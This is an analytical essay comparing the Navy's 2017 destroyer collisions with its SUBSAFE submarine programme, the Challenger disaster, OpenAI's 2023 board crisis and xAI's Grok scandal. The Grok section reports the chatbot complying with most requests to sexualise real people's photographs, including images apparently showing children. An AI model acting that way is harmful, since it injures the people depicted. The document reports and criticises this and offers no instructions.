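The models also leave out how an organization changes its own membership. One officer told Wong and Gerras that anyone who reported truthfully exposed himself to rivals, and that anyone planning a long career had to please the person above him. If that is common, honest officers will tend to leave or stop being promoted, and after some years the senior ranks will contain fewer of them. An investigator might then blame the army's trouble on the generals' character, although the promotion system had selected for it.

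## The US Navy's 2017 collisions and its submarine safety program

Comparing two parts of the same organization can help separate the effects of personality from those of structure. The US Navy draws its destroyer and submarine officers largely from the same academy and university programmes, and they share the same ranks, pay and traditions. If armed forces attract and promote people who cannot bear bad news, both groups should include many such people. But in 2017 two destroyers collided with merchant ships, killing 17 sailors, after years of warnings about their fleet, while the Navy has never lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme it has run since 1963.

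### Two collisions in 65 days

Early on 17 June 2017, the container ship ACX Crystal hit the destroyer USS Fitzgerald in the approaches to Tokyo Bay. Seven sailors died in their flooded sleeping quarters. The ships were on crossing courses, and the rules of the sea required the Fitzgerald to give way. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the bridge team did not take early and substantial action to do so and communicated poorly with the combat information center, where other sailors track nearby ships. The Navy's own findings, in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), describe small errors that accumulated and note the absence of the ship's three senior leaders.

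On 21 August the destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the crowded Singapore Strait when the sailor at the helm called out that he had lost steering. The steering still worked, but the crew had moved control of it to another console without realizing it. According to gCaptain, sailors searched the gauges and screens for the fault while the ship turned left across the traffic, and it collided with a tanker 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the call. Ten sailors died. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* identifies the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures.

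### Seven years of warnings

In 2010, retired Vice Admiral Phillip Balisle reported that the surface fleet was in poor shape. He recommended, among other things, that the Navy settle who had the final say on whether a ship was ready to deploy. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 7 September 2017, Representative Joe Courtney complained that the Navy had still not done so.

Vice Admiral Thomas Copeman told a Navy symposium in January 2013 that officers at sea were asking for more sailors and better-trained ones. According to ProPublica's *Years of Warnings, Then Death and Disaster* (2021), the Navy later asked him to retire early. Admiral Jonathan Greenert, then the Navy's most senior officer, denied that Copeman's criticism was the reason. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was, which is true of many possible cases of retaliation.

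The most detailed warnings came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. John Pendleton, who led its work on the Navy, summarized them for the Senate in *Navy Readiness* (2017). He explained that the planned schedule for destroyers and cruisers based in the United States gave 26% of their time to training and 19% to deployment. For those based in Japan, it gave 67% to deployment and none to training. Their crews had to "train on the margins", fitting training in when they could.

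The GAO published this in May 2015. The Pentagon largely agreed, but replied that the Navy was "well aware" of the risks and had accepted them to keep more ships in the region. The share of the Japan-based crews' certifications that had expired rose from 7% in January 2015 to 37% by June 2017, and most of those had been expired for at least five months. Eight of the 11 ships lacked a current certificate in seamanship. By then the GAO had made 14 recommendations on Navy readiness and related problems, and the Pentagon had carried out one.

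Crews were also tired. In the early 2000s the Navy cut the number of sailors on each ship to save money, without analysis to support the cuts. An internal study in 2014 found that sailors were working about 108 hours a week. The Fitzgerald sailed with about 270 people, when the Navy's standard called for 303.

At a hearing later that September, Senator John McCain read the Navy's leaders a list of problems from Navy and GAO reports written between 2010 and 2015. The secretary of the Navy agreed that the problems rang true before McCain told him where they came from. Admiral John Richardson, Greenert's successor, conceded that he had no explanation, according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Recent U.S. Navy Incidents at Sea* (2020).

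### Who signed the exceptions

When a ship's certificate was about to lapse, its captain had to write a risk assessment and mitigation plan, or RAMP. The plan listed what the crew had not done, what might go wrong as a result and how they would reduce the danger, for example by borrowing a specialist from another ship. Senior officers then decided whether the ship could sail. Defense News' *US Navy worked around its own standards to keep ships underway* quotes Bryan Clark, a retired submariner. He thought such a system suited a temporary rise in demand but had become the normal way of operating. Several retired senior officials told the reporter they had never heard of the RAMP system.

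At the House hearing, seven years after Balisle's recommendation, the Navy's witnesses disagreed about who made the decision. Admiral William Moran, the Navy's second in command, said it was ultimately the commander of the 7th Fleet, which operates the ships in Japan. Rear Admiral Ronald Boxall said the commander of surface forces, who trains and equips ships, approved all the plans.

The officers in both posts had warned about the fleet's condition. Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, who commanded the 7th Fleet, wrote after his dismissal that he had explicitly told the commander of the Pacific Fleet about his concerns, according to Splash247's *Retired Vice Admiral says US Navy knew of 7th Fleet's readiness issues*. ProPublica found that Vice Admiral Thomas Rowden, who commanded surface forces, had also warned that the fleet was vulnerable. The exceptions nevertheless multiplied while they were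 in charge. Each could object to the overall workload, but holding back a particular ship would have left undone a mission that commanders above them had assigned.

North Korea was testing missiles, and the Navy had to keep a set number of ships at sea that could shoot them down. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) found that the average cruiser or destroyer in the 7th Fleet spent 116 days under way in 2015 and 162 in 2016. Headquarters did not rank the tasks, so "every task was a priority". It also had nobody whose only job was to keep ships ready. The same commander prepared the ships and used them, while elsewhere in the Navy separate commanders did these jobs and could check each other.

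The lapsed certificates are weaker evidence than they first appear, because renewing them all on time might not have prevented either collision. The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) reported that the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the McCain six of ten, although the Navy objected to the findings. But both ships held current certificates in navigation, as did the two other ships that had serious accidents that year. The tests for those certificates were too easy and did not examine how a crew avoided other ships in heavy traffic, or whether the bridge and the combat information center worked together. In February 2017, assessors noted poor communication on the Fitzgerald's bridge for most of the individual exercises but left this out of their summary.

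### Challenger and the burden of proof

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organization can come to accept a danger like this. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. Engineers had first found a ring damaged by gas in 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. They studied it and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and the flights continued. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they studied that too and widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

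Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because earlier departures caused no visible disaster. She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, which allowed formal waivers, although she had expected to find them breaking the rules to keep to the schedule. When the rules permit the departures, nobody involved feels they are doing anything wrong, so the process is hard to stop.

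The evening before the launch, forecasters expected freezing temperatures overnight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold would stiffen the rings. The company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the rings on the coldest flight so far. On a call, NASA's managers attacked the evidence, pointing out that rings had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the call, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later told the presidential commission that they had been expected to prove beyond doubt that this one was unsafe.

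This reversal mattered because nobody could prove that the joint would fail or that it would hold, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. The engineers also had a stronger argument than they realized. They had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, where the damage seemed to have little connection with temperature. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

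### Did the Navy normalize its waivers?

In the 7th Fleet, a ship with a lapsed certificate usually sailed unless someone could justify holding it back, when it should have stayed in port until someone showed that the crew was ready. U.S. Navy reviewers found that the plans for such ships had become an "administrative acknowledgement" of the lapse, with no real evaluation of the risk. They also found that good results at sea had reinforced commanders' trust in their past decisions.

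A year or two without an accident is very weak evidence of safety when accidents are rare. Suppose each ship normally has a 0.2% chance of a serious collision in a year, and poor training raises this to 1%. With 11 ships over two years, the chance of no collision falls only from about 96% to 80%. A fleet whose risk had increased fivefold would still probably have had two years without a collision, and its commanders could easily have concluded that the certificates were a formality.

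However, Vaughan's theory fits the captains and local staffs better than it fits senior Pentagon officials. Normalization means that people stop seeing a departure from standards as dangerous, but the Pentagon's 2015 reply to the GAO described the risk and accepted it, which is closer to a deliberate gamble. The Pentagon may still have underestimated the risk, because officers approved exceptions one ship and one skill at a time. With 11 ships and about 22 certification areas, a lapse rate of 37% means about 90 lapses, and nobody seems to have been responsible for judging them together.

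Richardson, by contrast, told the Senate that "at the core, this issue is about command", and that even a captain with too little money and time must keep his ship safe. The Navy dismissed the captains and seconds-in-command of both destroyers, their squadron commander, the admiral in charge of the carrier strike group, and Aucoin. The Diplomat (2017) reported that the commanders of surface forces and the Pacific Fleet would also retire. Some of the captains' decisions were clearly poor. The reviewers also thought that a unit's culture depended heavily on its leader's temperament, and that some leaders under pressure stopped listening to their teams.

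But the shortage of training time predates most of these people. Aucoin took command in September 2015, four months after the GAO published its warning. Crews in Japan also told the reviewers that their captains could not say "no", whatever the consequences for the ship. A complaint that common is unlikely to reflect the character of a few captains.

Richardson also told the senators that he would like to give a medal to any commander who reported that a ship was not ready. Two months later, officers in San Diego asked Admiral Philip Davidson, who had led the Navy's review, whether they could really refuse to sail. According to an admiral who was there, Davidson replied angrily that if they could not do the job with what they had, "then we'll find someone who will". Officers around the world heard about the remark, and one said more than a year later that "Davidson is always in our head".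 Davidson later told ProPublica through a spokesman that he had meant only that another ship would go instead.

The U.S. Navy cancelled every RAMP in October 2017 and now requires any exception to be reported to a four-star commander. Admiral John Aquilino, who took over the Pacific Fleet in 2018, told Congress that only he could grant waivers (USNI News, 2019). But officers interviewed in early 2019 said that superiors were routinely granting waivers for ships with too few skilled sailors. One said that the Navy lent specialists to crews just before their tests, which made those crews look better trained than they were, much like the false readiness reports in the Army. The Navy had changed its people and one set of forms, but it still had more missions than rested, fully trained crews to carry them out.

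### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, which damaged electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. They also thought the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks had then frozen.

Tests during Thresher's last overhaul had found defective joints. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, a senior Navy engineer, told Congress in 2003 that the submarine had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. The shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and 14% fell below standard. The yard did not test the rest. If they were similar, more than 400 of the submarine's joints were defective.

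The Navy set up SUBSAFE that December. The programme is deliberately limited to keeping water out of a submarine and making sure the submarine can surface if water gets in. For every part that matters for either purpose, the shipyard must produce "objective quality evidence", a record of a measurement, test or observation that someone else can check. A skilled worker's assurance that a weld is sound does not count. If the record is missing, the Navy treats the part as defective, even if it is probably fine.

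Three groups have to agree before a submarine can dive. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. A separate technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and the manager can choose only among those. Safety and quality staff check that the evidence exists, and audit the submarines and the yards that build and repair them. None of these groups can overrule the others on its own, and a new submarine does not start sea trials without a certificate. The technical authority can approve an exception, but it does not need the ship for a mission. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can assess a model but cannot block its release.

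| | Destroyers in Japan before October 2017 | Submarines under SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | About 22 areas, from navigation to missile defence | Keeping water out and getting back to the surface |
| Evidence | Checklists and exercises | A record for each critical part |
| If evidence is missing | The ship usually sails with a mitigation plan | The submarine stays in port or works under limits |
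| Who allows an exception | Officers who also need the ship at sea | Engineers outside the operational chain of command |

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to accidents, or about one every three years. Many of them were primitive boats, so a fairer baseline is the period after the Second World War, when it lost three in 18 years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more since 1963, but it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, because the Navy had put off the full safety work to get the boat back to sea sooner. Nobody has established why it sank, so the postponed work may have had nothing to do with the loss. Better technology must explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, since the Soviet and Russian navies lost at least four nuclear submarines at sea over the same decades.

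In the mid-1980s the Navy reviewed the whole SUBSAFE programme because it was worried that discipline had slipped, and only then gave the safety and quality staff an independent office. The programme has also accepted false evidence. From 1985 to 2017 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. She later suggested that she had altered some results because she thought it was stupid to test the steel at −100°F. Neither the foundry's checks nor the Navy's audits detected the falsification, which a colleague eventually noticed.

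### High-reliability organizations

In the 1980s the Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying organizations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and two Navy aircraft carriers. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned this research into a list of habits, two of which are directly relevant to command failure.

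One habit is to treat small failures as possible signs of wider problems. On one carrier, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. The ship diverted its aircraft to land bases and searched the deck. The next day the commander publicly praised the sailor for reporting the loss. The Fitzgerald had at least three near misses in the weeks before its collision, but the Navy had no reliable way to collect reports of near misses across the surface fleet. The Navy promised one after the collision, but an officer told ProPublica in 2019 that crews were writing up incidents in Word documents that nobody analysed together.

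The other is deference to expertise. A carrier has a steep hierarchy in routine work, but when something goes wrong, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. This counts against Dixon's picture of military life, because the Navy trains some of its people to overrule a superior as well as to obey. But aviators command the Navy's carriers, so these ships do not show whether the officers who run destroyers would work the same way.

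U.S. Navy reviewers compared the results of routine equipment inspections on surface ships and submarines. Over two years, inspectors found an average of 35 faults in the navigation equipment of each cruiser, destroyer or minesweeper, six of them high-risk. They found six faults per submarine, two of them high-risk, although submarines had the same basic equipment. The inspectors attributed the difference to submarine technicians, who both operate and maintain their equipment and tend to be more proficient and hold higher standards.

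High-reliability research has the opposite problem from books about military disasters. Researchers mostly chose organizations because they were succeeding, so they could not show that failed organizations lacked the same habits. An aircraft carrier with a good safety record may also have been lucky. The political scientist Scott Sagan searched the records of the American nuclear weapons command, which had an excellent reputation for safety, and found many near-disasters that outsiders had known little about.

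### Perrow's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however good their culture is. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to think. Perrow's main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water the reactor needed.

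He thought no organization could manage both properties well, because complexity requires people on the spot to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires them to obey central instructions quickly and as rehearsed. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device can fail and makes the system harder to understand.

The McCain's collision looks a good deal like this. The crew tried to make steering easier by splitting the controls between two sailors, and in a few confusing minutes the system's extra flexibility left them unable to tell which console was steering the ship. The Fitzgerald's collision looks different, because its crew failed to get out of the way of a large, visible ship on a steady course, and more rest and practice would probably have prevented it.

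Perrow's theory is hard to disprove because he said such accidents would be rare, so a long safe record is consistent with it. SUBSAFE at least shows that people can make one kind of catastrophe much less likely in a complex, tightly coupled machine. The program does so partly by concentrating on a few failures that sink submarines and leaving the rest to others.

### Limits of the comparison

SUBSAFE does not cover navigation, so the closest comparison with the 2017 collisions is the submarine force's record of collisions, which is much less impressive. In February 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced underneath a Japanese fishing training ship near Hawaii, killing nine people. The captain was hurrying through a demonstration for civilian guests, and a technician whose data showed a ship close by did not tell him. In 2005 USS San Francisco ran into an underwater mountain at high speed,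 and one sailor died. The hull held and the crew brought the submarine to the surface, which is what SUBSAFE is for, but neither the programme nor the submarine force's culture had prevented the collision.

The two groups of officers also differ in selection and training. Submarine officers must qualify to run a nuclear reactor, and for decades Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the nuclear navy, interviewed every candidate himself. The Navy may therefore have selected more careful people for submarines. Rickover was famously domineering and seems to fit Dixon's type, but he required captains to write to him personally about their problems and was angriest when they hid them. His example suggests that a harsh leader can still get bad news if hiding a problem brings worse consequences than reporting it.

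The Navy can also be proud of its surface fleet. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 075* argues that the Navy's safety record over the past 30 years deserves praise, after a century in which accidents killed thousands of sailors. The 2017 collisions stand out partly because such deaths had become rare.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before leaving in 2026, has called for nuclear-style safety at AI companies, but submarines are easier to make safe. Engineers know how water pressure increases with depth and can calculate what a joint must withstand, whereas developers usually discover what a model can do by testing it after training. The Navy builds one class of submarine for decades, so it can learn from each boat, while OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days after announcing that it was on hold. The Navy is also the only customer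 for its submarines, so a shipyard cannot sell a rejected boat elsewhere, and no rival yard can win the market by skipping the tests.

An AI company could still adopt SUBSAFE's burden of proof. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before training runs continue would be a step in that direction. But unless someone outside the company could reject the documents, OpenAI would be building, accepting and inspecting its own work.

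## Leaders' power at OpenAI in 2023 and at xAI

OpenAI's board of directors had the formal power to say no to the person in charge, as engineers do under SUBSAFE. In November 2023 it used that power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. At the AI company xAI, there is no public sign that anyone could overrule the chief executive, Elon Musk. In the winter of 2025–26 its chatbot, Grok, produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, after Musk had reportedly complained that Grok's limits were too strict.

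A leader whom nobody can remove may tell his board little or dismiss warnings, whatever his temperament, because he risks nothing by doing so. Character may therefore not explain what happened in either case, even though several of Altman's former colleagues have accused him under oath of misleading people and Musk's dislike of content limits is public.

### What the directors had heard

In 2023 a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business. Altman sat on it with the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Helen Toner, an expert on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur.

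Toner testified in 2026 that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. This did not surprise her, because she was used to the board not being well informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Shivon Zilis, an earlier director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Boards do not approve every product, so not telling the board about one launch is not deception. But directors also alleged that Altman had lied or omitted information about safety processes and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund (Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, 2026).

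Senior staff also had complaints about Altman. In September 2022 Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wrote a list of criticisms that she apparently gave to him. It cited "constant panic" and shifting priorities, and asked him to bring his worries to her so that she would not hear them from others. The next year Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo for the independent directors, at their request. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his sworn testimony that he had wanted the directors to dismiss Altman, and that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati.

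The episode most relevant to safety concerned the deployment safety board, the internal group that reviewed models before release. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". Tokenfeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* adds that she checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and sent the model to the board anyway. The model was reviewed because Murati checked Altman's claim, but her answer doesn't establish whether he lied or had misunderstood the lawyers.

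### Five days in November

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He waited until several departures had left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That majority was fragile. In October 2023 Toner published an article that praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board. Sutskever at one point supported her leaving, because he thought publishing the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director.

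Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he felt that if Altman knew of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing email. This secrecy discouraged anyone from checking the claims. The memo named colleagues the directors might want to talk to, but Sutskever had not approached most of them and did not know whether the directors had. One section alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati for her feedback, yet Sutskever never spoke to the colleague who had sat in on her meetings with Altman. He later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

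On 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. Their public statement the next day said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Staff were bewildered. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and worked for Altman's return, exchanging 78 text messages with him in 14 hours. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced the decision. Murati had let her colleagues believe something different from what she had told the directors, much as Colonel Hawkins privately agreed with the CIA's count in Vietnam but publicly kept to his headquarters' ceiling. She said that she had wanted Altman to manage better, not to go, and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

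More than 750 employees, almost the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had offered to hire them all. Murati's signature came first. Sutskever also signed, and later said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Over the same weekend, the directors held a brief call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger, which Sutskever opposed. Executives told the board that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

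This may have been a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duty, but the employees had no reason to accept it. Many held a stake in the company and now had a job offer elsewhere. By 21 November the directors had agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's return and described Microsoft's role as an effort to stabilize OpenAI.

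OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they needed the staff to keep the company running without him. Any popular chief executive with a rich partner ready to hire his workforce would have had the same protection, so his reinstatement is good evidence of his power but not of his character.

### The review and the trial

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the previous board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors who dismissed him had acted within their discretion but hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance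 for Altman to respond.

That finding does not establish that he had been candid. OpenAI did not disclose which accusations the lawyers had confirmed. Toner and McCauley responded in a statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024). The new board did create an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which gave future employees with concerns like Murati's a way to report them without relying on Sutskever.

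Much more came out in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift towards profit went to trial. Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He said that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that he regretted the "misunderstandings" (California Insider, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

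A month earlier, Altman had admitted in a blog post, described by AI Directory's *Report questions Sam Altman leadership*, that avoiding conflict was one of his mistakes in the 2023 dispute. This is at least compatible with his critics' accounts. Murati's main complaint was that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. A manager who dislikes arguments can do that without planning to deceive anyone, although both people end up misinformed.

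Nearly every witness had something at stake.

| Witness | Account of Altman | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Lied to executives and set them against one another | Founded a rival company, but put his OpenAI stake at about $7 billion |
| Mira Murati | Was at times deceptive and created "chaos", but should have stayed | Founded a rival company |
| Helen Toner | Showed a pattern of dishonesty and of resisting oversight | Lost her seat after voting to dismiss him |
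| Shivon Zilis | Released ChatGPT without telling the board | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him |
| Sam Altman | Did not try to deceive the board | Defendant whom Musk wanted removed |

Musk's lawyer told the court that seven former OpenAI officials had called Altman untrustworthy, according to DW. The seven did not all form that view independently, because Sutskever took most of his evidence from Murati, and both of them influenced the directors. But the directors also had their own grievances, such as the ChatGPT launch, so the case against Altman does not rest on Murati alone.

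KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge adopted the verdict, dismissing Musk's claims. The claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict did not decide whether Altman had misled his directors.

### Grok's images

Grok is built into X, the social network that Musk controls. In December 2025 xAI added its image-editing tools to X, so that anyone with an account could alter a photograph someone else had posted. By the end of the month users were asking Grok to edit photographs of real women to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok was complying publicly.

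The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (OECD, 2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, describes all 3 million as non-consensual. That is probably an overstatement, because the trend may have begun with adult performers who asked for pictures of themselves. A second group, AI Forensics, examined over 20,000 of Grok's images from around New Year. According to Gold's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, 53% of the images of people showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similar clothing, and about four-fifths of these were women.

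The fullest account of how this came about is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, for which Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices, sometimes sleeping there, and pressed staff to make Grok more popular. He promoted a new metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. xAI had told staff who labelled Grok's outputs to skip sexual material, to avoid teaching it to make more, but had dropped the rule by that summer. From the spring onwards, one person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to undress someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

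For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three members, while rivals had dozens. Its main job was to prevent catastrophes, such as users building cyberweapons, so a larger team might not have stopped the images. A few senior people were responsible for handling everyday harms, and three of them announced in December that they were leaving. X's own safety staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. Their filters also worked by matching images against a database of known illegal pictures, so they would miss newly edited photographs.

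It is much less clear who warned whom. Siddiqui and colleagues cite two people for the claim that X's safety teams repeatedly told management that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. Gold cites one source for the claim that staff raised concerns with Musk himself, and those concerns were about inappropriate content in general. All the sources are anonymous, some may be the same people, and neither article quotes a written warning. The best evidence is a November 2025 report in The Information that X's staff feared the image tool could spread illegal material. The report appeared before the scandal, so hindsight could not have influenced it.

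Musk could also have learned of the problem from X, where a June 2025 post about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views. If he knew and went ahead, the failure was in his decision, not in anyone suppressing bad news. According to one of Gold's sources, Musk told staff at a meeting shortly before the scandal that he was "really unhappy" about restrictions on the image generator. He had long campaigned publicly against what he calls censorship, and in August he had posted that a "spicy mode" helps new technologies succeed.

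The company first blamed users. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and X said it was removing such material and suspending accounts. He later said he was "not aware of any naked underage images", which may be literally true, because the estimate of 23,000 covers sexualised images of all kinds. He attributed unexpected results to users hacking Grok's prompts and promised to fix such bugs immediately. xAI answered Gold's questions with an automatic email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

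xAI first limited image generation to paying users, then announced on 14 January that it had blocked everyone from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app. xAI also began to recruit more safety staff.

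The scandal helped xAI's business, at least briefly. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December. Production pressure is therefore part of the explanation for xAI's looser limits, but OpenAI and Google were competing for the same users and had kept much stricter ones. xAI was further behind, which may have made the risk look more worthwhile. Even so, the most obvious difference is that its chief executive openly wanted looser limits.

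### Studies of chief executives

In a New Yorker article reproduced by Readwise, Sutskever said that the people who come to lead AI companies are often "interested in power". Dixon's selection argument is similar, but it concerns a need for order rather than a taste for power. Psychologists have tested a similar idea by studying narcissism, which here means a trait of self-importance and hunger for admiration that everyone has to some degree, not a psychiatric diagnosis. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found that more narcissistic people were more likely to emerge as leaders, but were on average neither better nor worse at leading.

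Chief executives rarely fill in personality questionnaires for researchers, so most studies of companies infer narcissism indirectly. Cragun, Olsen and Wright counted five methods of measuring it in *Making CEO Narcissism Research Great*. Strategic Management Society's *Understanding How CEO Narcissism Can Shape Risk Taking* describes a study of 197 chief executives at 88 public companies over 20 years. The researchers scored each chief executive by pay relative to colleagues, the prominence of their photograph in company reports and how often the reports named them, then analysed the emotional tone in transcripts of board meetings. Narcissistic chief executives, by this measure, steered discussion towards taking risks. PsyPost's *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk taking* notes that the method could not capture the quality of the discussion and that all the companies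 were American and publicly traded. Neither OpenAI nor xAI was publicly traded.

The measure has a worse flaw as a way to tell personality from power. A chief executive who dominates the board can get higher pay and a larger photograph regardless of personality, so a high score may reflect that dominance. A link between high scores and risky discussions could then mean only that powerful chief executives get their way.

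Studies of overconfidence have a similar problem. One common method counts chief executives as overconfident if they keep stock options long after they could have cashed them in at a profit, but they might also do this to reassure investors. The effect of overconfidence on company performance was also uncertain, so Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues (2022) pooled 199 studies in *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*. *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* found that the relationship varies with national culture, so overconfidence may have different effects in different surroundings.

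Findings on narcissism and company performance depend heavily on how narcissism is measured. Chief executives' self-ratings show weak or negative correlations with performance, ratings by other people show small positive ones, and indirect measures such as signature size give inconsistent results. A correlation of 0.2 would account for only 4% of the variation in performance between companies (0.2 squared), so it would be little help in explaining any one company's results. None of this research could justify calling Altman or Musk narcissistic, and no researcher has publicly tested either of them.

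### Trait, preference or position

A lasting trait, such as resentment of criticism, should appear across different jobs and subjects, while a preference applies more narrowly. A calm, courteous person could share Musk's view of censorship and, with the same authority at xAI, would probably have given Grok much the same limits. A leader's position matters because it determines whether anyone can correct him, whatever his reasons.

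At xAI, Musk's stated preference and his position seem sufficient to explain what happened, and the case adds little support for a personality explanation. The restrictions of January 2026 also fit this reading, because Musk, in the same post, accepted tighter limits within weeks once governments in several countries were threatening action, although some of the limits applied only where the law required them. Minutes of the meetings before the scandal would help to settle the matter. They might show that Musk heard a warning about children's images, weighed the legal risk and accepted it, which would mean he acted on a preference. Temperament would be a more plausible explanation if he punished whoever raised the warning. The three safety staff left at about the time of the meeting, but the timing does not show why.

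The personality explanation is stronger at OpenAI, because several people complained about how Altman treated them, on matters from safety reviews to promotions of executives' rivals. But nearly all the complaints came from one company. Evidence of similar behaviour elsewhere would strengthen the explanation, and Sutskever's memo claimed that Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for such behaviour. However, Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never checked it.

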